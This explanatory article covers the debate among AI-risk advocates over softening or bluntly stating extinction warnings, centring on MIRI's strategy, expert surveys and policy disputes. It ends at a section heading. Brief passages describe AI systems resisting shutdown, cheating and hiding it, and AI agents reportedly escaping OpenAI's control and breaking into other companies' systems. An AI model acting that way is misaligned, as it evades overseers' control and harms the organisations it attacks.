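# Strategic Moderation and Blunt Candor in Warnings of Human Extinction from AI

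## What do the two sides disagree about?

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence believe it could kill every human being. They include company executives, academics and the staff of nonprofits working to prevent this, and they disagree about how plainly to say so. Some soften the warning so that officials and the public keep listening. Others think advocates should state their whole belief and ask for the policy that follows from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has led this second camp since it changed its strategy in 2024. People on opposite sides can still agree on how dangerous AI is and how soon the danger will come.

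The dispute depends on credences, the probabilities that people give to claims. Someone with a 40 percent credence in extinction from AI thinks it somewhat less likely than not, and should in principle accept a bet on either side at those odds. There are no past cases from which to calculate the right number, so well-informed people can reach very different credences from the same evidence.

### Why some researchers expect extinction

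The argument starts from the prospect of machines that outdo people at nearly every intellectual task, including AI research. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a loop in which an AI system creates a better one, which does the same in turn, and judges that today's abilities in programming, mathematics and research make the loop plausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, human researchers and computing centers could drive the loop together, so it need not involve a single program rewriting itself. The argument then holds that developers have no dependable way to give a system exactly the goals they intend, and that a system with other goals and superhuman skill would have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the last step in *Superintelligence*, which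 *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He argued that human beings "consist of useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)" and need many more resources to stay alive. A system that used all of these for something else would destroy humanity without any malice.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route in which no machine seizes power. Companies and states replace people with more competitive machines, first in work and then in administration and culture. Those that refuse to replace people lose out to the rest, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Humans end up without influence over their own civilization. Surveys often ask about this outcome and extinction in a single question.

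### How far informed credences spread

The best-known measurements come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads it, lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. For the 2024 round, Grace's team questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 percent or more. Of the same researchers, 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier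 development.

The earlier round doesn't quite support reading "over half" as a sign of growing alarm, because the upper end of its range was already over half. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and found that between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. One wording, which asked simply about future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, drew a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A mean three times the median implies that many researchers gave low probabilities and a minority gave very high ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those from a Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event on the subject and averaged 50.5 percent on a nearly identical question beforehand.

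Some social scientists object to asking AI researchers for a probability of extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024 they asked people who had published AI papers what one thing worried them most, and analyzed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at about 11 percent, and another 4 percent named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems to human intentions. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry most about something that seems certain to happen, such as a flood of misinformation. A person can therefore cite a large survey to tell a legislator either that AI researchers fear extinction or that they do not.

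Forecasts that define the event more precisely are lower. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10 percent if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 and 2 percent if it is slow. Extinction would be much worse than that and is presumably less likely.

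Individual researchers differ even more widely. The table draws on Alexander, on *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* and on the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Person | Credence | In what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, deep learning pioneer who runs an AI company | no figure; "isn't worried" | AI destroying humanity | Alexander |
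| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | over 10% | extinction within ten years | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, from AI itself or from people using it | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
| Geoffrey Hinton, deep learning pioneer who left Google in 2023 | 10–50% | AI destroying humanity | Alexander |
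| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction, no date given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 50% | "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level | Alexander |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
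| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | about 80% | AI killing everyone | Alexander |

The third column matters as much as the second. Williams's 70 percent applies only if governments and companies do nothing, and Amodei's range includes disasters that many people would survive. A speaker can give a much higher or lower estimate by choosing a different event, without changing any belief.

### What an advocate can soften

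Moderate advocates usually call the constraint they have in mind the Overton window. According to the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a think tank in Michigan, its senior vice president Joseph P. Overton developed this idea in the mid-1990s as the Window of Political Possibilities. It holds that only some policies are politically realistic at any time, and that politicians can support only those that a large part of society considers legitimate. The Center gives tough penalties for drunk driving as an example of a shift. Advocates worked for them for decades, all fifty US states now have them, and a politician who proposed to weaken them would be very unpopular.

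In the AI debate, people apply the term "Overton window" to claims as well as policies, so here it means the range of both that someone can voice in politics at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. According to the ethicist Rebecca Brown, Overton saw little point in advocating policies that the public finds unacceptable, since almost no politician will back them. He also thought that a think tank's proper work was to move the window until such policies became part of the debate. Moderate advocates draw on the first view and blunt advocates on the second.

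Suppose that an advocate has a 40 percent credence in human extinction from AI and a few minutes with a legislator, who asks how bad things are. The advocate could give any of these answers:

- "40 percent."
- "A serious risk."
- "AI may help terrorists."
- "About 5 percent."

If the advocate answers "40 percent," the legislator learns the advocate's actual estimate. If the answer is "a serious risk," the legislator has to guess, because the phrase could describe a 40 percent chance or a 2 percent chance. The advocate may also believe that "AI may help terrorists," but that answer concerns a different and smaller harm. The answer "about 5 percent" gives a number other than the advocate's real estimate. Whether each answer is honest is a separate question, and people who agree that the advocate should be tactful disagree about it.

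The answers differ in the probability stated and the harm named. An advocate can also soften the policy requested and the tone, and can change any one of these four without changing the others.

Leaving out the probability is perhaps the most common way to soften a warning, and a warning softened this way can still use very strong language. In September 2026, Chivers (2026) quoted Christiano in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. A reader cannot tell whether "meaningful" means 3 percent or 30.

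Advocates who warn of a harm other than extinction usually pick one that their audience already fears. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but far more damaging if they occurred. The voters rated misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The survey suggests why an advocate might talk about terrorism, but the researchers tested no messages, so it cannot show that doing so persuades anyone.

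On policy, the gap is between what a person wants and what they ask for. The 40 percent advocate might want an international halt to developing more powerful systems but ask the legislator only for a rule on reporting accidents. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but left open whether to use them. Some signatories may want only that, while others may want a halt but have settled for a request that a thousand colleagues would sign.

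Tone is the hardest of the four to define, because someone can state a 40 percent risk calmly or speak furiously about a lesser harm such as job losses. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, addressed both wording and manner in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. This describes strategic moderation exactly, but it is one former insider's account and names nobody.

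Strategic moderation means saying less, or something milder, than one believes about extinction risk in order to keep influence. Sincere moderation can sound the same. A researcher who thinks the risk is 5 percent and says "about 5 percent" is not softening anything, nor is one who speaks vaguely because the subject seems too uncertain for numbers. A person may also lower a high estimate for good reasons. Suppose an advocate's own arguments point to 80 percent, but many informed people find those arguments weak. If the advocate gives those people's views some weight and settles on 40 percent, then 40 percent is what the advocate believes, all things considered, and reporting it is not strategic moderation.

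Blunt candor means saying plainly how likely one thinks extinction is and what policy one wants, whether or not the audience seems ready to hear it. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 percent, wants no new laws and says so is as candid as someone who says 90 percent and demands a ban. LeCun is not part of this dispute because he isn't worried. It concerns people like the 40 percent advocate, who have something alarming to say and could say less. The two sides disagree about whether saying less is honest and which approach will get more done.

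### From reticence to the statements of 2023

For years, most people who thought AI was likely to cause disaster discussed this mainly among themselves. Alexander traces Amodei's concern to October 2013, when Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and others in a conversation with a 62-page transcript. In 2017 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, discussed the work on a podcast. In the passages Alexander quotes, he talks about "safety issues" and the hope that AI organizations would cooperate, but gives no probability of disaster. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, used similarly mild language in a 2015 open letter, signed by thousands, which said researchers should seek the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Nobody can tell from such wording how much of the mildness was strategic and how much reflected real uncertainty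 about a technology that barely worked yet.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the subject to a mass audience. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories were specific about the pause but more guarded about the harm. They raised it largely through questions, such as whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization, and did not say how probable it was.

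Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter, explaining in TIME a week later that it understated the danger and asked for too little. In the article, Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which states should be prepared to enforce by bombing a rogue data center. Yudkowsky added that many AI researchers also expected catastrophe, and that more of them dared to say so in private than in public.

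On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence warns of extinction but gives no probability. Rethink Priorities, a research group that studied why some Americans rejected it, noted that readers could take its comparison to mean that AI is as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it belongs roughly in their class, or that it deserves a place somewhere in the general portfolio of risks. This loose wording meant that someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 80 percent. With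 eight billion people alive, even a 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to call the problem a global priority. The sentence also included no request for a law or a pause, so the executives who were building the most advanced systems could sign it alongside people who wanted them to stop.

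## Why does MIRI say that advocates should state their full belief?

MIRI reached its position after two decades of other approaches. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He came to see this as a mistake, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment instead. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

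### From research to public argument

MIRI's staff had lost hope in research and become slightly more hopeful about politics. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, had written in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed." Some staff then found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

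Political work looked more promising because people outside the field had reacted to the warnings more sensibly than the staff expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later in 2023, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking those present for their probability of doom. In a written statement for the forum, Bourgon told the senators that human extinction is the most likely outcome if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. Bourgon added that the AI systems of the time posed no such threat.

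MIRI's staff were still not optimistic. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to. People who expect to fail anyway give up little by risking their access to officials, but the risk is greater for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and thinks quiet technical or regulatory work could halve it.

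Lisa Thiergart, dissenting in a footnote to the update, thought that research was still what MIRI did best, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators, government science advisers and decision makers in AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. On LessWrong, a forum where many people who study AI risk debate, a reader worried that if MIRI told everyone that alignment was too hard to solve in time, and the field then made progress or seemed to, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

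By June 2024 MIRI had also parted ways with its agent foundations team, who worked on the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. In the comments on that month's MIRI newsletter, a reader asked why an organization that wanted a pause would stop supporting the research that a pause is supposed to make time for. MIRI now says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment.

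### The strategy of May 2024

In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, explained that MIRI's public communications aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Duleba feared that ordinary politics would reduce most laws to "ineffective compromises." Officials would pass strong enough laws and enforce them, Duleba said, "if and only if" they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI would make a smaller request for an "off-switch," meaning controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, that would let governments halt dangerous development later if they chose to.

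Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. Elsewhere in the same document, Duleba describes a more ordinary ambition, saying that it helps to have MIRI's proposals under discussion even if they are not universally popular. This is close to Overton's own view of what a think tank is for.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay well within the Overton window, and build up credibility rather than risk it on strange claims. Duleba declined for three reasons. First, many other organizations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a "watered-down version." Second, audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them. Third, and most important to Duleba, MIRI's demands were so large that only "the full unvarnished message" would move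 anyone to meet them.

Duleba accepted that officials might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while, and that newcomers to politics were very likely making some mistakes. Under the plan, MIRI would not organize protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, and it hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky.

Howe admitted in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published in the first year. The staff all agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but they had surprisingly different ideas of how audiences think, and by spring Duleba had concluded that these differences were a major obstacle to finishing anything. The team tried out services for testing messages quickly, and Duleba held long conversations with people with varying knowledge of the subject. At the end of the year they still had more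 hypotheses than results, so MIRI had committed to bluntness before measuring its effect on listeners.

### The argument, step by step

Duleba had explained why MIRI would be blunt. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) asked everyone else to be blunt too, especially people who work in AI policy. Together, Duleba and Soares make four main claims, some stronger than others.

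Soares thinks that listeners copy a speaker's embarrassment or confidence. An advocate who seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone teaches listeners that the belief is shameful. One who treats it as a serious and widely shared concern, which Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have also voiced, is more likely to be taken seriously. A reader of the essay agreed, having found that an embarrassed manner came across as showing off. The claim is plausible, but nobody in the discussion offered more than anecdotes for it. It also concerns how advocates speak, not what they ask for, so it equally supports a moderate who confidently asks for a rule on reporting accidents.

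Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that speakers should be confident but objected to treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it. He said this makes listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they feel less free to ask why anyone would believe it. Shlegeris tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is "a huge deal", and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take people's things. Soares answered that nobody should pretend to find a belief obvious, and that advocates should start from something they are sure of, such as the recklessness of building superintelligence with little idea of how it works.

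Soares also argues that when advocates warn of a mortal danger but make only a small request, listeners notice the mismatch and suspect another motive. He asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual safety reports. He had in mind SB 1047, a failed California bill, though a friend who helped draft it drew the opposite lesson from its failure.

Only a listener who knows or guesses what the advocate believes can have this suspicion. A legislator who has never heard of extinction risk will not find a reporting rule odd. Such legislators have become rarer since 2023, because anyone can now look up what well-known advocates have said and signed. But the argument may count much more against hiding the larger belief than against asking for something small. MIRI's off-switch is much less than a halt, and MIRI avoids the mismatch by saying that it wants a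 halt and regards the switch as preparation. An advocate of reporting rules could do the same.

Duleba's "if and only if" makes two claims about officials, and both are too strong. Officials may pass a strict law without understanding the danger, because elected politicians want to please their voters. Duleba gives this as a reason for addressing the public. Officials who do understand may still do nothing. Soares reports that members of Congress praised the book in private but that none would endorse it publicly. He also cites J. D. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI disaster. When an interviewer asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Soares found the answer encouraging, since Vance was at least discussing the real problem. But the answer also shows that an official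 can discuss the real problem and see it as a reason to keep going. A weaker claim still holds, that officials who have never understood the danger are unlikely to write a law that addresses it.

The claim that other groups already fill the moderate role gives MIRI a reason to be blunt only as long as those groups stay moderate. It doesn't fully support Soares's advice, because if all the groups took it, nobody would be left to build coalitions and trade votes. The claim also depends on what staff at those organizations say in private, and Duleba named none of them.

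In the comments, Soares added that talking about milder harms uses up time with officials, confuses people who are trying to understand the situation, and can turn someone who agrees about extinction into an opponent over a minor rule. Shlegeris replied that if Soares meant that people should always tell politicians how they themselves see things, whatever the audience, this was "obviously false," though it might be good advice for Soares and many people they both knew.

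Another commenter, with a credence of about 25 percent, said they could not honestly tell officials that the race to build superintelligence "is ridiculous and should stop." At that credence, they argued, many ways of stopping it could make things worse, much as Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah gone did not get what they hoped for. Someone replied that people with such complicated views often tell outsiders that stopping is naive, without adding that they would stop if they could. The commenter admitted sometimes doing this and promised to mention the missing part more often. The exchange suggests that a full belief can be hard to state in one sentence, and that people who shorten theirs may leave out the alarming part.

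### Bold content and abrasive tone

Soares uses "cowardice" to mean failing to name the main problem or to say how bad one thinks it is. An advocate can avoid this and still be as courteous as they like. In Soares's example, an advocate tells a senator that they don't have to agree, states the belief plainly, offers to explain the reasons, and suggests working together in the meantime wherever their interests overlap.

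Whether a statement is courageous therefore depends on what the speaker believes. Someone shows courage by saying "this is your most likely cause of death" if they believe it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger does not show courage by saying only that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make biological weapons. Soares is equally critical of advocates who believe the danger is substantial but argue that even a tiny chance of extinction would deserve attention. Another commenter pointed out that people often hear that kind of argument and have learned to ignore it.

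Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can pass the test too. One commenter rejected the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, but agreed with Soares that people should plainly state a position they can defend without shame, such as that the threat is real and society is doing too little about it.

Several readers doubted that bold content can be separated so neatly from an overbearing manner. One noticed that in Soares's good examples the speakers say "I think" and leave the listener free to disagree, while in the bad ones they presume agreement with phrases like "we can all agree." If so, part of the difference between the good and bad examples is phrasing. Another reader took the call for courage much further and wanted advocates to call people who work on advanced AI evil and to ostracize them, which Soares had not asked for. Others objected that such treatment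 would cut off communication and that many of those people might yet change their minds.

Some policies sound violent however politely someone states them, and many people will remember only the violence. In the comment *I’m excited to see MIRI focus more on public communications*, a reader looking for possible mistakes in MIRI's record named the passage in TIME about destroying a rogue data center by airstrike, but doubted that it was a mistake. Soares has not retreated from this position. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares could imagine favoring air strikes even on Canadian data centers if those data centers had a real chance of producing a superintelligence.

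The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the problem of overconfidence more directly. In a passage that MIRI (2025) quotes in an appeal for donations, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth "will die," and that this is not hyperbole. A year later, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) called this only "the most likely outcome." Gioino reports that in October 2026 Soares put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50 percent. That figure can be lower than the one the title implies, because nobody may build such a system within the decade. Even so, an author who is 90 percent sure that everyone would die if it were built overstates their confidence by writing "everyone dies."

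### What the endorsements show

Soares's main evidence that bluntness works comes from the months before publication, when the authors and their colleagues asked people to endorse the book. Soares describes the responses by group:

| People approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
| People with a slight personal connection to the team, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church | Most gave a solid endorsement |
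| Famous people who received an unexpected email, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
| Media personalities who do not usually endorse books | Many offered an interview instead |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, and some gave private praise |

The most striking result is that five of the seven national security professionals praised the book. If only one in ten such professionals were willing to praise a book like this, a random group of seven would include five or more willing ones less than once in five thousand tries. But Soares doesn't explain how the team chose the seven, and people who want endorsements naturally ask those who seem likely to give them. Even if the seven were chosen at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 36 to 92 percent.

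Soares writes that this evidence is filtered in some ways and not in others. The most obvious filter is that people who dislike a book usually decline or don't reply, so hostile opinions rarely reach its authors and never appear on the cover. Memory is another filter, because Soares could not recall a failed approach among the people with slight connections, but suspected there had been some, since the team's table of attempts had "devolved into chaos." People who work in AI, the group best placed to judge the technical argument, mostly stayed silent. Some may have thought the book was wrong and others may have feared for their jobs, but their silence doesn't show which reason applied.

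A commenter who had worked on the endorsements replied that they would be surprising even if the team had picked only the best, because you usually "can't find cherries like those." That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks no respectable person would engage with the subject, since Bernanke, a very respectable economist, praised the book. His praise is much weaker evidence of how a typical senator would react, and no evidence of whether a milder book would have won more praise, since nobody sent one to a similar group.

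Soares also tells of a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI could improve itself and wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years. The moderate guests had clearly misjudged their audience. But the official already held this view, so nobody's candor had persuaded them, and an official who dines with people worried about AI is probably more interested in the subject than most. Soares concedes that some people suspect officials in these conversations only say what they think their supporters want to hear.

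The change may also have come from AI itself. Shlegeris thought that the Overton window in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI systems had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023, and that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it had shifted opinion at least as much as new abilities had. Soares also credited the people who had been bluntly presenting such demonstrations and arguments to Congress. The friend who had helped to draft SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising but pointed out that candor might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

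A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, described an attempt at the milder approach, which was to recruit people over other grievances and let them become concerned about extinction later. The organizers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The campaigner concluded that PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. This is one organization's experience, with no blunt appeal to the same artists for comparison, but it concerns mobilization, which book endorsements do not measure.

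### The book and the campaign since

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on September 16, 2025, and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its public supporters ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. MIRI says journalists were polarized, with some calling the book essential and others dismissing it. According to an online encyclopedia article on Soares, the Guardian's reviewer found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow."

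In December 2025 the staff thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. They reported that conversations with policymakers had become more productive and that some members of Congress, whom they did not name, had told them the book had influenced their thinking. The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had brought in. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, and its first fundraiser in six years raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target.

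The campaign grew anyway. MIRI (2026) reported in March that its communications team had expanded from 5 people to 13. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers had briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book at a congressional hearing in January and mentioned it when announcing a bill on keeping AI controllable. MIRI's staff welcomed the bill but still considered international coordination necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, had already described what MIRI wants from governments. The draft agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving people free to use current, safe applications.

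MIRI has since qualified its bluntness in one respect. In June 2026, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced MIRI's daily news service and explained that it would also cover jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content. The staff hoped that their honest opinions on these subjects would make readers more willing to hear about the long-term risks. The writers say what they think and MIRI still demands a halt, so this isn't strategic moderation. But it resembles the PauseAI campaigner's abandoned plan to win people's attention with more immediate concerns. Soares is less interested in such subjects. In the podcast interview that Gioino reports, he said, "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy."

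It has become harder to tell what the campaign itself achieves. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, their review of the book's first year, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control and broke into other companies' systems. Soares told the podcast's host that one of these attacks gave him hope because it had publicly demonstrated parts of the argument without any known lasting harm. People who became worried in 2026 may have been reacting to such events rather than to the campaign. Soares also misjudged the boldest warning of the year, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. A day or two beforehand, he had suggested that Coxon organize coworkers instead of quitting, and he later said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored the advice.

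In November 2026 MIRI and an agency called Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign with a video, meant for cinemas, that tells people they never agreed to the risks of superintelligence and invites them to refuse. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. The video doesn't define superintelligence or say why it would threaten "everything we love," so viewers learn mainly that extinction would be bad. Another user thought the advertisement was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. rcc's criticism is awkward for MIRI because its strategy depends on people understanding why AI would kill them, which an advertisement has little time to explain.

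## Why do other advocates temper what they say?

Many people who take extinction from AI seriously know MIRI's case for bluntness and still speak more mildly. Some want to keep their standing with officials, to get a law passed this year, or to win over people who care more about AI's effects on jobs and children. Others speak mildly because they think MIRI overestimates the danger.

### Credibility as a budget

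Wildeford (2014) made an early version of the credibility argument in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*. He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, and his argument had little to do with AI. He proposed that everyone has a limited supply of "weirdness points." Listeners will tolerate a strange belief from someone who otherwise seems normal, but each further oddity makes them doubt the rest. Wildeford added that he didn't think the evidence for this was very strong.

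His advice was to spend the points wisely, and for someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, saying so is probably the best use of them. They could dress conventionally, keep quiet about any other unusual opinions, and then give the warning plainly. So his argument is a stronger case against eccentricity than against candor. Another effective altruist objected that the supply of points isn't fixed. If Soares is right in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners copy a speaker's shame or confidence, a confident speaker will use up fewer points making the same claim.

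A stronger version of this argument is that advocates also damage one another's credibility. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Leicht wrote that the field had two political assets: respected experts, and genuine public support that nobody had organized. He thought a popular movement would endanger both, because most people outside the field don't know its arguments and would judge careful researchers by the most visible protesters, and because opponents would use the protesters' worst moments against everyone.

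Leicht's example is a proposal to stop US states from regulating AI, which 99 senators voted to strike down. He thinks they were responding to seemingly spontaneous opposition from figures such as Steve Bannon. If safety groups had been recruiting on the populist right beforehand, supporters of the proposal could have dismissed the outcry as manufactured. On this account, MIRI's bluntness risks other people's invitations to Congress as well as its own. Whether blunt groups hurt moderate ones is an empirical question, and Leicht concedes that they have sometimes helped in other movements.

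The writer Scott Alexander, arguing with a member of MIRI's staff on X, said readers often tell him that one of his essays got them to take AI risk seriously after MIRI had put them off. He suspected that Amodei hedges partly to reach people like them. Shlegeris, who defended many of the moderates in the same dispute, thought Alexander blamed MIRI far too much. He argued that most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI and is skeptical because a catastrophe within a few years sounds implausible in itself. If Shlegeris is right, a softer manner can help only a little, because people doubt the claim itself.

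### Laws that can pass

Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026, proposes deliberately limited remedies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for those remedies than for its warnings. Amodei reasons that laws, unlike a company's voluntary promises, can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the danger and may turn out to be right. He would start with limited rules and ask for stronger ones if evidence of an imminent and specific danger appears, which he thinks has "a decent chance" of happening. Disclosure by companies is one way to look for that evidence, and he insists that the search must also be able to show that there is no danger.

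Small rules are also easier to correct. Amodei says that Anthropic, in its voluntary safety policy, repeatedly drew lines that seemed important and later looked silly. Leicht similarly argues that if a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 operations for training a model, its central demand would have been unworkable by 2025.

Soares thinks that a mild bill can do harm even if it never becomes law. In his view, SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, gave everyone who followed the debate the impression that annual safety reports would more or less deal with the problem. He also thinks it may have turned Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance against what looked to them like regulation of an ordinary technology industry. Soares would have written a bill openly aimed at preventing extinction. Shlegeris answered that a stricter bill would have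 been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. The companies and investors who lobbied for the veto would have been very unlikely to switch. He also thought that SB 1047, though weak, would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

Soares mostly concedes that his version of the bill was less likely to pass. He recalls saying so at the time and arguing that it would improve the public conversation, though he admits that hindsight may have shaped the memory. But the mild bill failed too. Amodei reports the same experience on a larger scale. He writes that American policymakers have largely rejected even export controls on chips and "judicious" regulation, because there are trillions of dollars to be made. If officials also turn down modest requests, advocates gain less by making them.

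Passing gradually stronger laws also takes time, and Amodei thinks AI that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields could be one or two years away. He may be right about both the laws and the timing, but then the first laws would have to produce evidence for stronger ones very quickly. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable," and by September he was calling for a slowdown. His request may have grown with the evidence, as his method intends, or he may have asked in January for less than he already wanted. The essay doesn't settle which. Whether small laws generally lead to larger ones is a political question that extends well beyond AI.

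### Allies who come for another reason

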